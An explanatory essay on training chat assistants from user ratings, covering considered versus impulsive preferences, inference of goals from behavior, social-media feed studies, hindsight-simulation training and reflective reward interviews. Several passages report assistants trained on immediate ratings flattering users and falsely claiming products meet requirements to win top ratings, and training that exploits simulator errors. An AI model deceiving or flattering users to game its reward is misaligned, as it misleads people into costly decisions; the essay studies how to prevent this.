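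How long these users had to think matters most for premise 4. For about six months, subscribers could choose between GPT-4o and its successors from a menu. Someone who still preferred GPT-4o in January had a lot of experience with both and had probably read plenty of criticism of the model. That preference was much more considered than a rating given to a single message in the heat of the moment. A company that claims to respect reflective judgment can't ignore users who reflect and still want the warmer assistant.

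OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This suggests most people didn't feel strongly about it, but only paying users could use it, and they had to select it themselves. The percentage also doesn't show whether those who chose it were mistaken.

A critic could reply that GPT-4o had created the attachment that later led users to defend it, as in Bob's case. That is possible, and Kirk and colleagues found that people became sadder about losing a friendly chatbot as the weeks passed. But familiarity alone doesn't discredit an attachment, any more than it discredits love of a hometown. To discount the users' judgment, the critic would need evidence of something worse, such as that users had false beliefs about what the model could do or wanted to stop using it but couldn't. Sam Altman made a similar distinction in August 2025. He said he would be proud if people were getting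 closer to their own goals, but that it would be bad if ChatGPT was steering them away from their long-term well-being, however they defined it, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to.

Harm to other users is a better reason for removing the model. Several lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. If a company can't keep a model available and still protect vulnerable users, it may have to withdraw the model from everyone. It can do so without claiming that the people who miss the model are confused. Retiring an old model because it is expensive to maintain isn't paternalism either, since the aim isn't to benefit the users who lose it.

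It is harder to justify telling those users that they don't really want what they say they want. Infante and colleagues observe that paternalism becomes easier to accept when we describe the choices it prevents as mistakes. Yudkowsky is willing to imagine a superintelligence acting on wishes that people don't yet have, but he is much stricter about how humans should treat each other. He writes that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." He thinks our guesses about other people's deeper wishes are too unreliable, and our urge to run their lives too strong, for us to overrule them. He makes an exception for cases such as parents and children.

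Companies can often avoid the conflict by offering a choice. OpenAI's newer models let users adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm, so someone who has thought about it and wants a warmer assistant can choose one, but that choice doesn't give the assistant permission to mislead them.

### What a modest premise 4 can claim

The arguments support giving extra weight to a later judgment under fairly narrow conditions. It should come from the same person, correct a mistake that the person recognizes, stay the same on different days, and not depend mainly on what the assistant has told them since. A user who changes to B after learning the truth about the mother's house meets these conditions, but one who changes to B in a fit of guilt may not.

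Even then, a developer may not need to give the later judgment more weight than the first. In the earlier example, the result depends on how the developer counts the 20 people who switched from A to B.

| Weight on the later choice of those who switched | Split between A and B | A's reward lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 to 45 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 50 to 50 | 0 |
| 50% | 45 to 55 | −0.20 |
| 100% | 35 to 65 | −0.62 |

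B comes out ahead as soon as the later choice gets more than a quarter of the weight. More generally, if a% of people choose A at first, s% later switch to B and nobody switches the other way, the two answers tie when the later choice gets a weight of

w = (a − 50) / s

If 20% of all raters switch from A to B on reflection, a first-round majority of less than 60% for A disappears even when both judgments count equally. A majority of more than 70% survives even when only the later judgment counts. Whether the later judgment deserves more weight than the first therefore matters only for majorities between 60% and 70%. In the studies of ordinary preference data, the more agreeable answer won about 55 to 59% of the time, so its majority would disappear even with equal weighting if a fifth of all raters switched away from it. But nobody has measured how many raters would switch away from flattering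 answers.

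## Inferring considered preferences from behavior

Even if a user's considered judgment deserves extra weight, developers still have to find out what it is. Premise 5 is that they can do this well enough to train on the result. The cheapest way would be to use the huge records companies already have of what people click, rate and reply to. If developers knew how people's choices go wrong, they could infer from these records what people would have chosen with fewer mistakes, much as someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos too high can subtract two kilos. This assumes that people have settled preferences behind their choices, which some economists doubt.

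### One user, two ways of deciding

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might decide that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would move it. Refilling the bowl would be safer if the guest had been eating salad.

Their model splits each user into two decision processes. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, such as a post or video. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's actual preferences. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one; otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that system 1 may keep the user there too long.

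The results depend on four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of doing something else instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which the researchers call "moreishness."

The average session then has

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

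The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The second covers the rest, when each further item lowers utility by W and adds no benefit. If the total utility would be negative, the user stays away.

The same formulas can describe a chatbot if we treat each exchange of messages as an item. Suppose v is 3, W is 1, q is 0.5 and p is 0. The average conversation lasts two exchanges and has a utility of 4. The company then redesigns the assistant, and the average rises to five exchanges. At least three different redesigns could have this effect.

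| Version | v | q | p | Exchanges | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Helps with more of what the user came for | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Ends every answer with a teaser | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Spreads one answer over several messages | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The three redesigns would score the same in an A/B test that measured only conversation length, although one more than doubles the user's utility and another cuts it by three-quarters. If the company made the teasers slightly more tempting, raising p above 0.8, the utility would turn negative and the user would quit. Engagement can therefore rise steadily until a user suddenly quits.

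A stronger pull isn't always bad for users. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also made each exchange worth 4 instead of 3, utility would rise from 4 to 5.

A company needs other information to tell the redesigns apart. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. With the teasers, users want two exchanges and have five, so p/(1 − p) is 3 and p must be 0.75. Or it could insert a suggested break and see how many people leave. Neither check would detect the padded answers, because those users want all five messages. But padding makes opening the assistant less worthwhile, so people with better things to do would use it less often. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking the number of active users for this kind of reason.

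The model doesn't support premise 4, because it assumes that system 2 represents the user's real preferences. Like present bias, it fits return visits and long conversations better than it fits a thumbs-up.

### What users can teach an algorithm

Users might be able to correct the algorithm themselves by being careful about what they engage with. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead they would have to plan. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to engage, system 1 determines for how long, and the algorithm optimizes for engagement.

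One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode that keeps people talking but may delay their progress. Suppose some users benefit most from this mode and others from a franker one, but everyone talks longer in the affirming mode. If the first group is large enough, the chatbot will offer everyone the affirming mode. A user who would do better with the franker mode can decline the session, which lets the algorithm infer what kind of user they are. But they get no benefit from that session.

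Say a frank session is worth 10 to this user and an affirming one 8. Over five sessions, accepting the affirming mode gives 5 × 8 = 40. Declining once and then getting the frank mode gives 0 + 4 × 10 = 40. Declining therefore pays only for someone who looks more than five sessions ahead. In general, the user's planning horizon has to exceed

r_frank / (r_frank − r_affirming)

where each r is the value of a session. If the affirming session were worth 9, the user would have to look more than ten sessions ahead. Users who don't plan that far keep accepting the affirming mode, and the algorithm keeps offering it.

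A button that lets users show they don't want the affirming mode can make this easier. Clicking it takes a little effort, but it gives the algorithm the information it needs, so the user no longer has to give up the whole session. If people talk twice as long in the affirming mode, the user can accept it almost half the time and still steer the algorithm away from it. If the effort of clicking lowers the session's value by 1, the first session is worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 on average, and the required horizon falls from 5 sessions to 3.5.

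Shirali assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how different users behave. Someone angry at midnight may not know what each option is worth to them, and people with present bias are likely to plan least. A developer who wanted to help these users could skip the strategic game and treat the click as an answer to a question.

### Inferring the goals of people who give in to temptation

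If developers know what kind of mistake people make, they can allow for it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for imaginary diners who discount later rewards hyperbolically, the pattern the β–δ formula approximates. Alice, who is naive about her impatience, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut store and she goes in. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

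The researchers' program works backward from the observed routes to the diner. It starts with many possible diners, who differ in tastes, beliefs, impatience and self-knowledge. It calculates how likely each would be to take those routes, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which diners are most plausible.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can favor the option a person chose less often. Suppose a diner is equally likely to be a donut lover or a cafe lover who is easily tempted. On any given day, the donut lover buys donuts with probability 0.9 and takes the long route to the cafe with probability 0.02. For the tempted cafe lover, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. We then see the diner buy donuts twice and take the long route once.

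- Donut lover: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.016
- Tempted cafe lover: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036

The chance that the diner prefers the cafe is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.016), or about 69%, even though they chose donuts more often. The long route provides most of the evidence, because someone who preferred donuts would have little reason to take it.

In a similar case with three outings, Evans and colleagues' full model gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe trip as random noise. The researchers also showed the outings to 50 people, and 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe, which is close to an even split. Because the diner is fictional, there is no real preference to check, so this result can only show that the model's answers roughly match people's judgments. When other participants had to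 explain a single route without any background, they often suggested something simpler than temptation, such as the diner not knowing that a closer donut store was open.

In a chat, the equivalent of Beth's long route might be a standing instruction against flattery. A log of thumbs-ups contains few such clues.

Knowing exactly how someone discounts the future may still not be enough to determine what is best for them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a person who joins a gym planning to exercise but, because they discount non-exponentially, would rather go home once they get there. An assistant could encourage the exercise or advise against joining, but neither is clearly best until somebody decides whether to go by the person's preferences when they join or when they arrive. Skalse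 and Abate also prove that for people who discount this way, behavior alone generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best course of action.

### Three explanations of one thumbs-up

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which mistakes their program would look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without deciding this in advance. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation but can't see either part separately.

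Suppose a user gives answer A a thumbs-up. Here are three explanations:

| What the user wants | How the user rates |
|---|---|
| A | Picks the answer they want |
| B | Picks the answer they don't want |
| Neither more than the other | Picks A regardless |

All three explanations predict the same tap. More ratings don't help us tell them apart, because we can extend each explanation to fit whatever the user does next. If the user picks B in the morning, they may now want B, they may now want A and still be picking the wrong answer, or they may always pick A at night and B in the morning.

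Armstrong and Mindermann show why choosing the simplest explanation of people's behavior fails to identify their preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

1. Anyone who has a complete explanation can reproduce the behavior by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself.
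2. We can turn that program into any of the three explanations by adding a few lines. For the first, we define the reward as 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for anything else.
3. The three explanations are therefore all close to the shortest possible length.

A sensible explanation is probably longer. The user might want peace with the sister but make choices distorted by anger late at night. Making this precise would require specifying how strong the effect is, when it occurs and how it interacts with every other bias. The researchers argue for this last step but don't prove it. They point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for deciding.

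Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from one in which the user wants the opposite and plans badly enough to produce the same behavior. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet, although he has been playing confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

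The result matters because more realistic disputes have the same structure as the implausible case in which users always reward the answer they want least. Suppose a user rates answer A above answer B at midnight. One person says the user wanted A, and another says the user wanted B but rated A higher out of anger. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

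People guess each other's goals every day. When someone runs for a train and misses it, we don't conclude that they wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann think we can do this because we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. We can't get these assumptions from observation alone. RLHF already relies on one of them, that people usually choose the answer they value more. This assumption is built into the Bradley-Terry formula, and it rules out the second explanation of the thumbs-up.

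Another option is to start with cases where people's goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such cases to learn how people's behavior relates to their goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, so their serves show what they believe will work. A developer could measure how much agreement sways raters on factual questions, where the right answer is known, and subtract the same amount from ratings of personal advice. This would work only if agreement sways people equally in both cases, which is doubtful when someone asks for advice in the middle of a quarrel.

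Developers can also run experiments. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a passive observer can be unable to tell a biased user from an unbiased one whose environment has different payoffs, and intervening can separate them. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so an experiment helps only with a further assumption. For example, if a developer delays the rating until morning and the user switches to B, the developer still has to assume that the delay removed an error and didn't change what the user wants.

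*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this kind of correction to chat ratings. It adjusts how rational each particular response is assumed to be, rather than discounting every choice in a situation that invites bias. Suppose a developer looks at the 55 people who chose A and the 45 who chose B, thinks flattery probably swayed those who chose A, and halves the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula for their choices only. The best-fitting lead for A changes from 0.20 to about −0.6, so training would now favor B. Since the ratings are the same, the reversal comes entirely from the developer's belief that choosing A is a sign of error. A developer with the opposite belief could correct the data the other way.

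### Asking Twitter users what they want to see

Social media offers a large-scale test of whether people's behavior matches what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm selected tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies and retweets. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

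Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher (0.06 standard deviations) than the most recent tweets, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with tweets in time order. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but it was misleading for political tweets.

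Some kinds of behavior may be better guides to considered preferences than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they valued with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

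Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies hardly matched them, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. This explanation is tentative because the data on people's own reactions came from only 149 users, and only 6.8% of those reactions were replies. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the explanation is right, a company could improve its data without asking users anything, by giving more weight to deliberate actions.

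Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if not and 0 if the user was indifferent, then built the feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly 20 available. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's, and left users happier.

Nearly all the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other side. The new feed contained less hostility toward the user's own side, but about as much toward the other side as before. People had asked for a more pleasant feed that also agreed with them more. A chatbot trained on the same kind of question might learn to drop cruder flattery but keep taking the user's side.

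The small pool of tweets may explain part of this, since it may have included few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the new feed contained much less hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

Asking users what they want also produces far less data than watching what they do. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms therefore survey some users and train a model to predict how others would answer. The same method could work for chat ratings, but if the surveyed users answer without much thought, the model will learn to predict unconsidered answers. The Twitter users went through about 20 tweets in one sitting, so they may not have thought much about what they told the researchers they wanted to see.

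## Asking for ratings after the outcome is known

Developers who infer considered preferences from old ratings have to guess how those ratings went wrong. They could instead ask for ratings after people know the outcome. A shopper who has unpacked a television can check whether it has the right resolution rather than trust the assistant. But outcomes take time, and few people return to a chat to report them. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by showing raters a plausible simulated outcome before they judge the advice.

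### How hindsight simulation works

They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In a shopping chat, it has four steps.

1. A language model playing the customer asks the assistant about three televisions. The assistant can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the televisions or none.
3. A simulator, another language model, works out what happens next, such as whether the television that arrives has the resolution the customer needed.
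4. Only then does the customer rate the advice, knowing both the conversation and the outcome.

Customers who rated the advice immediately would skip the third step. Each customer visits two stores with different chatbots and picks the store with the better service, which produces preference data that developers can train on in the usual way.

The third step changes what a rating measures. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value, which depends on b(s), the probability the user assigns to each possible situation after reading the assistant's answer. Hindsight simulation aims to reward the hindsight value, which uses the simulator's probabilities instead. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user more hopeful, which changes b(s). The assistant can't influence the simulator's probabilities, so it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better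 decision.

In the sister example, Answer A had a foresight value of 0.6 and a hindsight value of −0.4. If A praises the draft even more and raises the user's confidence that the message will work from 80% to 95%, the foresight value rises to 0.9. The hindsight value stays at −0.4, so the assistant gains nothing from the extra praise. If waiting until morning, as B suggests, is worth 0.1, then praise that persuades a user to send the message instead of waiting lowers the hindsight value from 0.1 to −0.4.

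This works only if the simulator doesn't see the assistant's answer. Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution, but the assistant says that two do. A simulator that read this might accept it as fact and describe the customer happily watching films in 8K, which would reward the lie. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator can still make mistakes, but the assistant's claims can't cause them.

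Training can still exploit those mistakes. If the simulator predicts that angry messages succeed 60% of the time instead of 30%, sending one is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than waiting, so training will favor A. Because the rater also remembers the conversation in the fourth step, a charming assistant may still get slightly higher ratings.

In the shop example, it is easy to keep the simulator from seeing the assistant's answer, because the product table exists separately from the chat. In the quarrel, almost everything a simulator could know about the sister comes from the user's messages. If the assistant calls her manipulative, the user may repeat that in a later message, and a simulator that reads the user's account will then see the assistant's opinion.

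A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N days, the estimated difference in value between two assistants is wrong by at most

δ^(N+1) · R / (1 − δ)

where δ is ordinary impatience, as in the present-bias model, and R is the gap between the best and worst that a single day can bring. With R = 1 and δ = 0.9, simulating 30 days reduces the possible error from 9 to about 0.4. With δ = 0.99, it only reduces it from 99 to about 73. A month is therefore long enough for someone who cares little about next month, but much too short for someone who cares about it almost as much as today.

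### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as both the simulated user and the simulator.

They set true utility at −1 if the user's choice didn't meet the user's requirement, and at 0 if the user chose nothing. For a suitable choice, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when the cheapest one costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

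Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility in all three settings. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model, unlike DPO.

| Algorithm | When customers rated | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
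| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed, yet nearly all gave the top rating. PPO did more damage than DPO, probably because PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing those that score well, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set.

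A utility of 0.18 is a big improvement but still not very good. If each feature were equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, about 70% of the scenarios would include a suitable product, so a perfect adviser would score about 0.7. PPO did only slightly worse with a less accurate simulator, reaching a utility of 0.12 when the researchers used the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model.

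The researchers also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, and rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

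The two versions got almost the same immediate ratings, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After people learned the outcome, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The first version also had a higher regret rate (64% versus 23%) and a lower average utility (−0.16 versus 0.43). An A/B test that collected only immediate ratings would have shown no meaningful difference between the two versions.

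The study used only ten scenarios, with answers generated in advance. The version trained on immediate ratings made false claims in eight of them, while the other version made none. The results therefore mostly show that people are unhappy when they find out a chatbot misled them. The participants weren't really buying anything, so they may also have been quicker to return a product than in real life.

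The shopping training also affected performance on other tasks. Training with hindsight improved models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common falsehoods, while training on immediate ratings lowered them. On a test of detecting made-up information in answers, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 57% to 50%, about the level of guessing, after training on immediate ratings. After training with hindsight instead, it scored 58%.

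Apart from the study with 200 people, these results depend on a language model's judgment of what customers would like. Liang and colleagues compared that model with people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and it agreed with the majority every time. But a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts. Choosing between an honest store and a dishonest one is also easier than judging advice about a family quarrel.

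The assistants tested were small and are now old. The July 2026 version of the paper covers the same three settings, and no test on a much stronger model seems to have been published. Liang and colleagues expect the method to work better as simulators improve. But a stronger assistant might tell fewer crude lies about televisions, so hindsight ratings would have to correct subtler faults, such as leaving out the sister's side of the story.

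### Asking raters to imagine the next few months

Developers can also ask raters to imagine the outcome themselves, without a simulator. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, fitness trainers and counselors. The raters read posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, each with two popular Reddit comments, one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5.

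They ranked the four replies first by overall effectiveness and then by long-term benefit, with the instruction for the second ranking to "Imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next few months." GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about level in the first ranking. In the second, GPT-4o moved ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin, and both models increased their lead over the Reddit comments.

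In a second experiment, 49 raters compared Reddit comments and GPT-4o answers that an AI had edited, either on its own or using experts' suggestions. They ranked Reddit comments edited by the AI alone first for overall effectiveness, but preferred GPT-4o answers edited the same way for long-term benefit. The wording of the question can therefore affect which answer a company trains on.

The long-term question may not have improved the rankings. Raters thought GPT-5 was slightly less focused on pleasing people than GPT-4o, yet it was GPT-4o that gained. They also answered the long-term question second, so a second look at the replies may explain some of the change. And they were judging advice for strangers they knew only from a post.

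A more basic problem is that a rater who imagines the future still relies on b(s), the beliefs left by the answer. Someone who wrongly believes that a television has 8K resolution will imagine months of watching it in 8K. Asking raters to imagine the future can't correct a false belief, though it may help when they have ignored later effects altogether, like users who take a thumbs-up to mean "did you like that?"

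Collecting these ratings is at least cheap. Kumar and colleagues paid each rater about $2.80 (about 21 minutes at $8 an hour) to rate eight replies and rank them in both ways.

### Waiting for real outcomes

A developer has to wait and then ask users to find out what happened. Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran a trial in which eight participants rated chats again after about 44 hours. They paid each participant $40 to $100 and collected 71 pairs of ratings, or about $4.50 to $11 per pair, although the money also covered a daily diary. Participants gave a second rating to only 39% of the recorded conversations, partly because the question appeared only when a matching email arrived.

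The emails also created a privacy problem, because the browser extension had to read people's chats and emails to choose the right moment. It kept their browsing history on their own computers and asked before sharing any of it, but three of the eight still wanted finer control. A matching email also doesn't show that the person followed the advice, let alone that the advice caused the result. A reminder after two days would be less intrusive, but might come before anything had happened.

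Keeping people in a longer study is expensive. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus for finishing, and sent them three reminders for each of the five daily sessions. Sessions averaged 26 minutes and the intake survey took about as long, so the pay came to roughly $56 for each person who finished. No company could pay ordinary users that much for feedback on every answer.

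A follow-up with a low response rate can still show which of two answers users regret less. Suppose 30% of users regret following A and 20% regret following B. If 10% of those with regrets reply to the follow-up, compared with 30% of everyone else, the regret rates among the replies are 12.5% for A and 7.7% for B. Both are much too low, but B still looks better. Now suppose that following A meant sending an angry message, and users who regret it are so embarrassed that only 5% of them reply. A's regret rate among the replies falls to 6.7%, and A looks better than B.

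Developers could also measure an outcome directly, such as an exam result or a standard well-being score, but they would have to estimate how much one answer contributed to it. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned people to topics and still found no lasting effect of personal advice on well-being.

A common rule of thumb is that a study needs about 16/d² people per group to detect a difference of d standard deviations. If one piece of advice changed life satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations, detecting the change would take about 40,000 people per group, but about 20 buyers per group would be enough to detect the difference between regret rates of 64% and 23%. An outcome closely tied to the advice, such as whether the user returned the television, is therefore much more useful for training than general well-being.

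Even a clear result applies to a whole conversation, so developers still need to work out which messages to reward. Ashton Anderson and colleagues discuss this problem in *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls on companies to offer a mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. The cheapest method they describe scores each answer for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check whether these habits lead to better outcomes.

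A more demanding method is to train a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out, and reward each message by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that the user will be glad of the advice rises from 50% to 60% after the first message, then drops to 30% after the second. The first message earns +0.1 and the second −0.3. The rewards add up to the total change in the prediction, so an assistant can't earn more just by prolonging the chat. The most demanding method is to compare whole conversations by their eventual results.

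The researchers also respond to the objection that follow-ups are too noisy and intrusive for training. They point out that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's long-term outcomes and gets little scrutiny. This is a good reason to collect some follow-ups, but it doesn't show that they are reliable enough to train on. The researchers suggest using them first for evaluation, which takes far less data. A few thousand follow-ups could show whether people tend to regret the answers that a reward model scores highest.

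| Method | Delay | Cost | Dropout | Privacy burden | Crediting one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcome | None for users | Mostly computing | None | Low with invented users | Easy, because the simulator can hold everything else fixed |
| Imagined future | A few extra minutes | About $3 per rater | Low | Low | Depends on the rater's guess |
| Follow-up question | Days or weeks | About $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings in one small trial | High | High if software reads emails, lower for a simple reminder | Hard, because other things happen in between |
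| Measured outcome | Weeks to years | Usually the highest | High | Often the highest | Hardest, and needs large randomized groups |

### Bad luck and false beliefs

Hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes, but a rater usually sees only one. The traveler's two flights, for example, are on time 95% and 70% of the time. If a simulator draws one outcome for each, only the more reliable flight is on time in 28.5% of comparisons, only the other is on time in 3.5%, and the two do equally well in the rest. With enough comparisons, training would still favor the more reliable flight.

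A simulator can also run the same decision many times. A rater who learns that 19 of 20 simulated travelers arrived on time is less likely to blame the advice for the twentieth's delay. Rare disasters are harder to catch this way. If a message has a 1% chance of ending a relationship for good, then about 90% of the time none of ten simulated outcomes will show it, and the rater will probably approve of the message.

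Real follow-ups don't help with a false belief that the user never discovers, such as the shopper's belief that the television is 8K. Simulation has an advantage here, because researchers can give the rater information that the shopper would never have found out. Liang and colleagues' simulated buyers always learned whether the product met their requirement.

But they usually learned nothing about the products they hadn't bought. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said the $950 model was the only match. The customer bought it, got the adjustable racks and had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. Oracle hindsight, a version that reveals everything about all the options, would have shown the customer the cheaper model.

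If an assistant convinces a user that their sister is a narcissist and the user stops speaking to her, a simulator might predict years of relief, and the user might report relief in a real follow-up. The company has no table of facts to reveal here, because it doesn't know what the user is missing either. Someone else would have to supply those facts.

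## Asking people to reflect, and writing down standards

A simulated outcome helps most when the company has facts that the user lacks, and in a family quarrel the company usually has none. But the user may already know enough to judge the answers better if prompted to think about what they want from their sister. Some researchers have built AI interviewers that prompt this kind of reflection by asking people about their reasons. Companies mostly use the cheaper method of writing down what a good answer looks like and having an AI model grade answers against that description.

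### Interviewing one person

Blair, Larson and Law built an interviewer that gives each person their own reward model. Their paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a five-step process.

1. The person names a quality they want an AI to have, such as respectfulness, and the system picks a few varied examples of an AI's behavior.
2. The person says whether each example shows the quality, and why.
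3. A language model proposes which features the person seems to be going by, and suggests others they might consider. The person responds to both and can go back and revise their earlier answers.
4. The system searches a new set of examples for the one it is least sure about, and asks the person about that one.
5. The whole conversation goes into a language model's prompt, and the model then judges new examples as it expects the person would.

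In step 4, the uncertainty about an example is

U = 1 − |p_yes − p_no|

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities the model gives to the two possible verdicts. If they are 95% and 5%, U is 0.1. If they are 55% and 45%, U is 0.9, and the person's answer will tell the system much more.

The researchers tested the method on two simple tasks, neither of which involved chat answers. In one study, 21 people judged whether a character on a small simulated farm behaved respectfully as it collected apples and garbage among other characters' orchards. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when it might harm either of two groups. After the interview, each person labeled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of those cases to test how well each method predicted that person's labels.

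| Method | Examples from each person | Respect on the farm | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with reflection | 4 (farm) or 6 (cars) | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, without reflection | 4 (farm) or 6 (cars) | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on one person's labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The farm scores give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score about 50%. Reflection added 9 points on the farm and 12 in the car dilemmas. The car dilemmas involved nine people, so the gain there could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

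For the cars, however, 30 plain labels worked much better than the interview. They would also take less time to collect, about seven minutes at the rate people labeled 50 dilemmas (about 12 minutes), compared with more than 18 for the interview. Nearly everyone cared about the same things in these dilemmas, mainly the number of casualties and the traffic rules. People disagreed far more about respect. They used 12 different features to judge it, and only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same set. Advice about a sister is probably more like the farm, because families differ so much in what they consider rude.

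The interviewer ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so a current model would probably predict people's labels better. But part of the gain from reflection may not be real, because participants labeled the test cases after the interview. If the interview changed their idea of respect, it also changed the answers the model had to predict. The study doesn't show whether participants would have given the same labels a week later.

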